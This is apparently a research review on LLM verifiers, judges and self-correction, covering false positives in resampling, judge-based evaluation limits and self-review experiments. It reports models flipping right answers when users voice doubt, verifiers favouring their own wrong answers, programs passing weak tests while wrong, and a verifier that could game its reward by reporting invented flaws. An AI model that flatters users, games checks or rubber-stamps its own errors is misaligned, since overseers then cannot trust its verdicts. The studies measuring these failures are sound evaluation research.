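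The even spread of wrong answers also matters. Some problems have one tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people who get the ball's price wrong say 10 cents. If every mistake leads to the same wrong answer, $m = 1$ and only 69% of accepted answers are right, even though the solver and verifier never influenced each other. If wrong answers are instead scattered over thousands of numbers, two independent attempts that agree are almost certainly right.

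Using more judges has a similar weakness. Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies $f$ by a larger factor than it multiplies $t$. In one constructed example, 60% of wrong answers are convincing, and a judge accepts these 75% of the time and the other wrong answers 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers ($f = 0.47$). With enough votes, all the convincing wrong answers pass and all the others fail, so $f$ rises to 0.6. If $t$ stays at 0.9 and the solver is right 40% of the time, the accuracy of accepted answers falls from 56% to 50%.

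In released data from eight LLM judges, increasing the number of votes from one to nine raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It left the average ceiling unchanged on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

### Resampling against imperfect tests

The ceiling so far applies to one question, or to many equally hard ones. Mixing easy and hard questions lowers it. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$ as before, a solver that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half still averages 60%. The ceilings are 95% on the easy questions and 49% on the hard ones, so resampling until every question has an accepted answer gives 72% overall, compared with 77% if all the questions were equally hard.

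The formula's 77% is correct for a single pass, which leaves many of the hard questions without an accepted answer. Further draws add accepted answers, mostly to hard questions. Lu and colleagues treat the accuracy of accepted answers over a whole dataset as the accuracy that endless resampling would approach. This estimate is too high when questions vary in difficulty but the verifier's error rates stay the same, although their measure did track the results of real resampling.

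In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ask how many attempts are worth making when wrong answers are penalized. In their model, tasks are either easy or hard. Each rejected answer makes it more likely that the task is hard, and an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard task.

They set the model's values from tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The solver is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The verifier accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following chances for each attempt, provided the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones:

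| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Verifier accepts a right program | Verifier accepts a wrong program | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, because a third would be expected to do more harm than good. If the harm is twice the good, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the good, it is best to make none. This calculation does not count computing time, so only false positives limit the number of attempts.

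To test this on real programs, Stroebl and colleagues used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and a much larger set, HumanEval+, to judge which programs were correct. They did the same with MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounded each number down to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

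They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set of tests more often than those from stronger models. For some weaker models, the programs that passed were less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, so no number of attempts could bring those models up to its accuracy. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the penalty was low, the best number was much higher for some models, such as those in the Code Llama family, because their false positives increased only slowly with more attempts. The researchers could not explain this difference.

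The models are old and the numbers will have changed, but any false positive rate above zero still imposes a ceiling. A proof checker is a sound verifier, so it imposes no such ceiling, and a solver that occasionally finds a proof can keep trying.

Later work supports the main point but also shows how far away the ceiling can be. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematics answers that a verifier had accepted. The more attempts it had taken to get an answer accepted, the larger the share that was wrong. LLM judges that did the same rechecking underestimated the problem. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, the verifier picks which partial solutions to continue. This beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind it with many.

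By contrast, Iyengar proves that accuracy with $N$ attempts is lower by at most $N$ times the average false positive rate than it would be with a verifier that accepts the same right answers and no wrong ones. If that rate is 0.1%, ten attempts lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. The best number of attempts can therefore be large if the tests are good. Iyengar's method uses a small labelled sample to choose this number, along with the models and the amount of checking. On new tasks, its best versions came within a percentage point of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

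"False positive rate" has two meanings in this work, which can make the findings look contradictory. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted programs that are wrong is higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured $f$, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found that it rises with the solver's strength, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but it measures a different quantity, and both findings can be true. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak solver is right 10% of the time and $f$ is 1.5%, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong solver is right 90% of the time and $f$ is 31%, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs to begin with.

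### How many expert labels a judge can replace

All of these formulas depend on $p$, $t$ and $f$, and measuring them requires answers reliably labelled as right or wrong. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how many expert labels another model's verdicts can replace.

In this setup, a developer wants to know a model's accuracy $p$. A judge model can grade as many answers as the developer likes, but experts label only a few. The judge's verdicts alone may be misleading, so the developer uses the expert labels to correct them. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 100,000 answers. On 200 of those, the judge approves 81% and the experts approve 74%. The judge's approval rate seems to be 7 percentage points too high, so the developer subtracts 7 from 80 and estimates that $p$ is 73%.

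Statisticians call this kind of correction debiasing, and this version is prediction-powered inference. The corrected estimate is right on average, but the 7 points come from only 200 labels, and collecting more verdicts from the judge does not make that figure any more certain. The researchers prove that no unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average, can reduce the number of expert labels by more than a factor of

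$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. The factor is then at most two. So when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, a developer still needs at least half the expert labels.

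For example, suppose a strong model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 50 mistakes, as many as the failures the developer is trying to count. At best, the judge flags all 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so half its flags are false alarms. In that case $\rho^2$ is about 0.47, and a job that took 1,000 expert labels now takes about 530. If the judge instead misses 25 of the wrong answers and flags 25 right ones, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.22 and the job takes about 780.

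The savings on real benchmarks were mostly smaller than the limit. The researchers calculated the largest possible savings factor for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

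Without a correction, a judge can even rank models backwards. If several models are right on every question the judge gets right and differ only on the others, each additional right answer adds a disagreement with the judge, so the best model gets the lowest score.

The factor-of-two limit on label savings applies when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at solving. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four. A judge can therefore replace many more labels on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, even if the model is stronger than the judge overall.

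Error rates also vary between questions. The theorem needs only their averages, but the variation is a problem for methods that assume a fixed $t$ and $f$. On the GPQA science questions, Iyengar found that both rates changed with difficulty. With 64 answers to choose from, a forecast using the same pair of rates for every question predicted that nine judge votes instead of one would add 10.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8.

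*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares methods that estimate the judge's error rates with methods, like prediction-powered inference, that correct only its average bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rates. They restrict $t$ and $f$ to a plausible range, and one version of their method estimates them separately for answers grouped by the judge's confidence. The theorem about unbiased methods doesn't apply because their estimate is slightly biased, though less variable. Compared with the best alternative they tested, the version with groups cut the mean squared error by up to about 30%, and the version without groups by up to about 9%. The improvement was largest when there were few expert labels.

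## Experiments in which a model reviews its own answers

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. A method called RCI raised accuracy by about 7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Reflexion did well on questions that require combining several facts, and Self-Refine got models to include more of the required concepts in short texts. Later that year Huang and colleagues reran tests from all three papers and found that the gains depended on outside information or on poor instructions for the first answer.

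### How the early gains arose

Their procedure used three prompts. The first asked for an answer, the second asked the model to review it and report problems, and the third asked the original question again with that feedback in view. The model could go through up to two rounds of review. RCI and Reflexion had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so a review could repair a wrong answer but never damage a right one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with this stop signal and without it:

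| Model and test | First answer | Reviews with stop signal | One review, no signal | Two reviews, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The stop signal can raise accuracy a lot even when the new answers are random guesses. On a five-option CommonSenseQA question, a guesser who learns that the first answer is wrong and gets two more tries among the other four will find the right one half the time. Guessing this way on the questions GPT-3.5 first got wrong would raise its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

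The prompt's instruction to find problems probably contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA without the signal. The wrong options in this test tend to look relevant, so a model that doubts its answer has a plausible alternative to switch to. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy still fell every time. Llama 2 lost 20 points or more in most cases, but some of GPT-4-Turbo's losses were as small as half a point, which is one question in a sample of 200.

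A review also takes extra calls to the model, and majority voting is a simpler way to use them. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is chosen. On GSM8K, a version of GPT-3.5 got 76.7% with one answer, 82.5% with three votes, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which three copies of the model read and criticized each other's answers. Debate did worse than voting with the same number of responses, reaching 83.2% with six and 83.0% with nine. They did not compare voting with one model reviewing itself, but voting would almost certainly do better, since one round of review took three calls and left GPT-3.5 slightly less accurate than its first answer.

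The Self-Refine result had a different flaw. The model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, while the feedback prompt told the model to identify any that were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test, review raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. Adding "include all of the concepts" to the first prompt raised the share to 81.8% without review, and reviewing those texts lowered it to 75.1%.

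Kamoi and colleagues looked for the same flaws across the literature in their 2024 survey. They concluded that no major study had shown a model improving its best first answers to general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. The failures they list include arithmetic, code, planning and the graph-colouring experiments of Stechly and colleagues. The exceptions are tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, or after fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 examples. They warn that even then the comparison can be unfair, because a model allowed to use a search engine only during the review could have used it for the first answer.

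### Finding an error and repairing it

When a model fails to correct its answer on review, it may have missed the error, or found it and been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to puzzles such as sorting words, tracking swapped objects and doing arithmetic, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one puzzle, PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order, and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were.

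Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%, while PaLM 2 never got above 25% on its own solutions. Asking about each step separately helped models locate real errors but also made them report errors in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect that this happened because each extra question was another chance for a false alarm.

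To test whether mistakes could be fixed, the researchers told the system where the first one was. The system had PaLM 2 rewrite that step until it came out differently, with up to eight tries, and then continue from there. Depending on the puzzle, 18% to 44% of the wrong answers became right. Restarting from a random step fixed only 5% to 22%.

Knowing where the mistake was therefore helped a good deal, although part of the gain came from simply trying again. "Correct" is used in a modest sense in the paper's title, since PaLM 2 was not told what had gone wrong and did not have to work it out. It got many of these steps right on another attempt, so at least some of its errors were slips. More than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle.

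### "Are you sure?"

Sometimes a user prompts the review by expressing doubt. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had ten models answer questions from seven classification tasks, challenged every answer, right or wrong, and recorded the model's final answer. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on how the user questioned the answer. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Claiming that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it by 22.8. The models gave the user's doubt far too much weight, though some weight is reasonable because people in real conversations mostly question answers that look wrong. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B, one of the models, on made-up conversations of this kind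 removed 60% of the drop, which suggests that much of it came from behavior that training can change.

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their reviews carried some information about which answers were wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of its first answers were right, so out of 1,000 questions it would change about 92 right answers and about 35 wrong ones. Even if all 35 wrong answers were corrected, its accuracy would fall by 5.7 points. The measured drop was 6.4 points.

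### Review by newer models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, puts this arithmetic into a formula. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it ruins, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

Review pays only if $r/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right at first. Its review repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers and ruined 31 of the right ones, so $r$ was 27% and $h$ only 2.5%. It was almost 11 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to ruin a right one, but at that accuracy it needed a ratio above 12, and it lost four answers overall. (The test cut off much of the model's reasoning at a token limit, so it may do better with more room.)

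Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 82 combinations of model and task. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of these combinations, whereas in the 2023 experiments it lowered accuracy every time. The losses occurred in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from given correlations.

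However, some of the gains are suspect. The largest on GSM8K took Llama-3.1-8B from 17.4% to 43.0%, but this model normally scores far higher than either figure. The set-up probably weakened its first answers, and the second pass may have made up for that more than it corrected errors in reasoning. Self-Refine's poor first prompt also weakened the first answers. In a separate test on BoolQ, all five review prompts lowered average accuracy across 11 models. The neutral prompt did the least harm, and pushing harder for a change spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

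The task matters too, as the theory of easy checks would predict. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models SAT problems, which like 3SAT are easy to check, and every model improved:

| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, after review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
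| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% |

At most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong. The share was 9.3% when Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. That was more than a quarter of the answers it had initially got right. The review corrected 10.6% of all answers, and accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. Across the subtasks of another reasoning benchmark, the average gain was larger where other AI models had rated the answers as easier to verify.

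These results are more encouraging than those of 2023, but Stav and colleagues did not compare review with majority voting, so it remains unclear whether review was the best use of the extra calls. The strongest models also gained least. They have fewer errors to correct, and Stav and colleagues suggest they may already correct themselves while reasoning towards the first answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading models, cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose errors are deeper. None of these review experiments includes the best models of late 2026; the most capable model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, came out in late 2025.

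### Six verifiers and the same wrong answers

A verifier that accepts its own wrong answers may accept everything. Jin and colleagues designed a set of tests, VeriMap, to find out whether models accept their own mistakes more readily than those of other models. They used six small open-weight models that can read images and five sets of medical questions, for instance about which organ a scan shows or whether it shows disease. In ordinary self-review, where each model judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, 48.5% of the verdicts were wrong. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the rate of accepting wrong answers was higher than the rate of rejecting correct ones.

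In the main experiment, each of the six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers that the six had given, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. Every verifier received the same prompt, which did not reveal which model had written the answer. Every acceptance was a mistake, since all the answers were wrong.

Comparing raw acceptance rates would still mislead. Suppose one model accepts nearly everything, and another writes wrong answers so plausible that they fool everyone. Either would accept many of its own errors without treating them differently from anyone else's. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates several influences at once and also lets individual questions vary. Slightly simplified, it is

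$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{accept})}{\Pr(\text{reject})} = a_v + b_g + c_d + s_v\,[v=g] + u.$$

$a_v$ is the overall leniency of verifier $v$, $b_g$ is how convincing solver $g$'s errors are to all verifiers, and $c_d$ accounts for differences between datasets. The bracket $[v=g]$ equals 1 when the verifier wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $s_v$ measures the effect of authorship. The last term, $u$, covers differences between questions and inputs, including questions on which a particular verifier is unusually willing to accept answers. If a verifier accepts any answer to a question because it knows too little about it, that effect should therefore mostly end up in $u$ and not in $s_v$.

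The odds ratio for each verifier is $e^{s_v}$, where odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers to a question, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The smallest odds ratio, 2.32 for Lingshu-7B, would raise those odds to about 3.5, so the model would accept 78% of its own comparable wrong answers. The largest, 8.53 for MedGemma, would raise them to 12.8, or 93% accepted. All six odds ratios were well above 1, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of them.

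A smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers suggests that models favour their own answers in general, and their own mistakes more strongly. On average, the six verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers. The difference between these two gaps is statistically significant for the group as a whole, but not for any single verifier after correction for multiple tests. The preference for right answers could arise without any bias towards a model's own work, because a verifier that solves the problem again will tend to reach its earlier answer, right or wrong, and accept it.

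Jin and colleagues also tried to repair self-review with a method called MirageCheck. The model answers again without seeing its first answer, and any disagreement is turned into a narrow question about the image. The model answers that question without seeing either candidate, then decides which candidate the observation supports. Balanced accuracy rose from about 55.5% with ordinary self-review to 61.2%, where accepting every answer would score 50%. MirageCheck took about nine model calls per answer. In a five-turn loop of verification and revision, ordinary self-review lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, while MirageCheck left it nearly unchanged at 41.3%.

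### Training a model to check itself

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on math problems in two ways. They rewarded one version for each right answer and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. Each batch of answers to judge had equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so always accepting or always rejecting gave no advantage.

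Learning to solve did not make the 1.5-billion-parameter model a better judge of its own answers. All three sizes of model then judged solutions by a different model, with the following accuracy:

| Qwen2.5 size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

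The largest model is a partial exception, since training it to solve problems made it almost as good at verifying as training it to verify did. Three model sizes are too few to tell whether the asymmetry disappears in larger models.

The transfer in the other direction was more surprising. Models trained only on verdicts solved new problems about as well as models trained on solving. The verdict-trained models averaged 21.7% against 20.2% at the smallest size, 29.5% against 28.5% at the middle size, and 38.4% against 38.9% at the largest, and their reasoning was shorter at every size. This seems to conflict with the result from Razin and colleagues, whose small model learned to recognize routes through a graph without learning to find any. The tasks may explain the difference. Checking a route only requires following it, but judging a math answer often requires solving the problem, so training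 on verdicts may also have been practice at solving.

Competition proofs are harder to use for training because they have no final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on them using a separate verifier. Before the training, the solver tended to mark its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. To build the verifier, DeepSeek had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and rewarded a model for matching the scores.

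Under this reward, a verifier could still earn full credit by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that weren't there. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. Including its assessment in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so some of it may reflect the verifier learning to satisfy this particular meta-verifier.

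The solver then had to submit a proof together with a review of it. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the review for 24%. If the review is otherwise faultless, the rewards are:

| Proof | Solver's own score for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore pays better than hiding it, and the best strategy is to fix the flaws before submitting.

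With heavy computation, generating up to 64 candidate proofs at a time and reviewing each one 64 times, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own reviews. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 reviews, and on the others the model could usually identify the real gaps in its argument. This self-review was much better than prompting alone had achieved, though the evidence comes from a few dozen problems in one subject.

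In both projects, the ability to check came from outside the model. Chen and colleagues labelled every training answer by comparing it with a reference answer. DeepSeek started with experts' scores. In its last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts: a proof got a low score if enough reviews found a flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed, and full marks if no review found a valid one. But the models that produced these labels had learned from experts. The finished models can review their work without reference answers or expert scores because they already learned from them in training.

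### Why a model accepts its own mistake

A model that accepts its own wrong answer may not know enough to see the problem. It may also repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake, or tend to agree with whatever the prompt suggests. In an experiment where one model answers and then reviews, each of these causes produces the same result, a false acceptance.

In one of their smaller tests, Jin and colleagues took answers that Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted and asked it about a conflicting answer to the same question. It accepted both answers in 63 of the 68 pairs where one was yes and the other no, which is hard to explain unless the model has a tendency to agree. The same tendency may also explain why GPT-3.5 erred in the opposite direction when Huang and colleagues told it to find problems. Lack of knowledge probably makes this worse, since a model with no grounds for a verdict can rely only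 on the prompt.

However, a tendency to agree with the earlier answer can't be the whole explanation. When the six medical models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they corrected only 125 of 1,503. In 1,138 cases they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. They may have used the same faulty reasoning again, or lacked the knowledge to answer and produced the same guess. The study also ran many of its calls with randomness turned off, which makes repetition more likely.

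Another test gave five of the models the fact they needed, so ignorance should not explain their errors. They had to judge, for example, whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image. When told the coordinate that settles the question, they were right in 60.4% of the verdicts they gave, compared with 54.8% without it. So they often failed even when they only had to compare two numbers. Similarly, GPT-4 misjudged nearly half of PaLM 2's solutions to word-sorting puzzles, even though sorting four words takes no specialist knowledge and the mistakes were not GPT-4's own.

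## Experiments that pair different solvers and verifiers

When a model reviews only its own answers, a poor result may come from the verifier, the answers, or the use of one model for both roles. Researchers can separate these causes by giving several models the same questions and having each model judge all the answers. The results form a grid with a row for each solver, a column for each verifier, and self-review on the diagonal. Each row compares verifiers on the same answers, and each column shows how one verifier judges answers from different solvers.

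Song and colleagues filled in such a grid for four sizes of Qwen2, an open model family from 2024, on the GSM8K school math problems. These were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. Each solver answered every question 128 times. The verifier labelled each answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the researchers kept the answers to which it gave the highest probability of being correct. The table gives the generation-verification gap, in percentage points:

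| Solver | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +3.4 | +8.4 | +13.4 | +24.9 |
| 1.5B | +5.2 | +5.3 | +11.8 | +21.6 |
| 7B | +4.9 | +5.3 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The gap mostly grows with verifier size and shrinks with solver size. It is negative in the bottom left corner, so the smallest model must have rated the largest model's wrong answers higher than that model's right ones.

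The evidence that the 7B model is biased towards its own work is weak. In one comparison, it improved its own answers slightly less than the two smaller models improved them. But when the verifiers explained their reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the 7B model did better on those answers than the smaller models did.

Several things could explain why the gap shrinks down a column. A strong solver leaves less room for improvement, may make subtler mistakes, and tends to fail on harder questions. A grid of gaps mixes these effects, and separating them requires measuring the verifier's error rates on the same questions for every solver.

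### Why strong solvers' mistakes get through

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured those rates with GPT-4o and 14 open models from 2024 and 2025. The 4,444 questions covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered each question 64 times. To compare how well verifiers caught different solvers' mistakes, the researchers used only questions that every solver had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer from each solver for each question.

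The verifiers caught a far smaller share of the strong solvers' mistakes, even on the same questions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every other verifier showed the same trend. Most verifiers accepted the great majority of right answers from weak and strong solvers alike, so the solver's strength mainly affected how often they caught mistakes.

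This verifier's false positive rate, $f$ in the earlier formula, is 0.32 for the weak solver and 0.83 for the strong one. Even if it accepted every right answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 3.1 for the weak solver and only 1.2 for the strong one.

Zhou and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check wrong answers for surface errors, such as contradictions, bad arithmetic or a missing final answer. These errors were rarer in the wrong answers of stronger solvers. In the strong solvers' wrong answers that the team examined by hand, an early mistake, such as a missed case, was followed by reasoning consistent with it, so the later steps didn't reveal the mistake.

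Filtering can therefore narrow the accuracy gap between a weaker and a stronger solver. On a set of 181 fairly easy math problems, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. The effect was smaller across whole subject areas, where filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of models.

### When the verifier solves the problem again

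The verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues read the verifiers' explanations and found that they often worked out their own solution and compared the answer with it. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1-mini the correct answers and had it check GPT-4o's explanations for mistakes in these solutions. On hard problems, it found a mistake in 39.1% of the explanations for GPT-4o's wrongful rejections. The other 60.9% had another cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

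The share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected, however, showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Re-solving may explain this too. A verifier that has reached a wrong answer itself will still correctly reject most other wrong answers, but only because they differ from its own.

With few options, a verifier that checks answers by re-solving the question can do worse than guessing. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer. When the solver is also wrong, they pick the same wrong option half the time, so the verifier rejects only half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for the balanced accuracy below 50% that they found on the hardest reasoning questions, many of which had three or four options. With ten options, a verifier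 that is always wrong would reject eight-ninths of the wrong answers and have a balanced accuracy of about 44%.

If verifiers work by solving, better solvers should be better verifiers. On average they were, but the relationship depended on the difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On one band of hard math problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as verifiers.
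- On the easiest math problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues think that on hard problems, none of the models was a good enough solver for the differences between them to matter. On easy problems, all the verifiers can find the answer, and the better ones are those that also detect subtle flaws in another solver's argument.

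GPT-4o's advantage as a verifier over the small Qwen2.5-7B shrank on the easiest and hardest problems and when the solver was strong. Choosing the cheaper verifier therefore loses less in those cases, but neither verifier helped much there, with gains of about 10 points at most.

Most of these verifiers answered without long reasoning. Strong solvers' mistakes were still harder to catch for two Qwen3 models that reason at length before each verdict. But with the longer reasoning, these verifiers caught more mistakes on easy problems than on hard ones.

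### Checking one's own answers, a relative's or a stranger's

In a larger experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether it matters which model wrote the answer, using 37 open models from 2024 and 2025 and nine benchmarks. In the main comparison, 21 post-trained models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as a smaller Qwen3), and those of other families. Verifier gain was smallest for a model's own answers and largest for those of other families. Verifiers that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

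This comparison doesn't establish that verifiers favour answers from their own model family. A strong model that checks its own answers is checking a strong solver, whereas many of the models in other families are weak. The verifier in the theory section gained 17 points with a solver that was right 60% of the time, but it would gain less than 3 with one that was right 95% of the time. Comparing false positive rates has the same problem, because the results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that a strong solver's mistakes are harder for every verifier to catch.

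Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They turned the solutions of 12 models into numerical vectors that represent the solutions' meaning, and compared the vectors for each pair of models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. When the solver and verifier came from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Model strength may explain part of this, because strong models may resemble each other. The families also overlap, because the four "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own R1 model.

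Two other experiments control for the solver's strength. The regression by Jin and colleagues, which gave odds ratios of 2.3 to 8.5 for a model's own errors, adjusted for how convincing each solver's errors were to verifiers in general. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) keeps the set of answers fixed and changes which model or panel chooses among them. On all seven benchmarks, a panel of models from other families chose among DeepSeek-V3.2's answers better by consensus than DeepSeek-V3.2 did alone. The improvement could come from using several models or from using different ones, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

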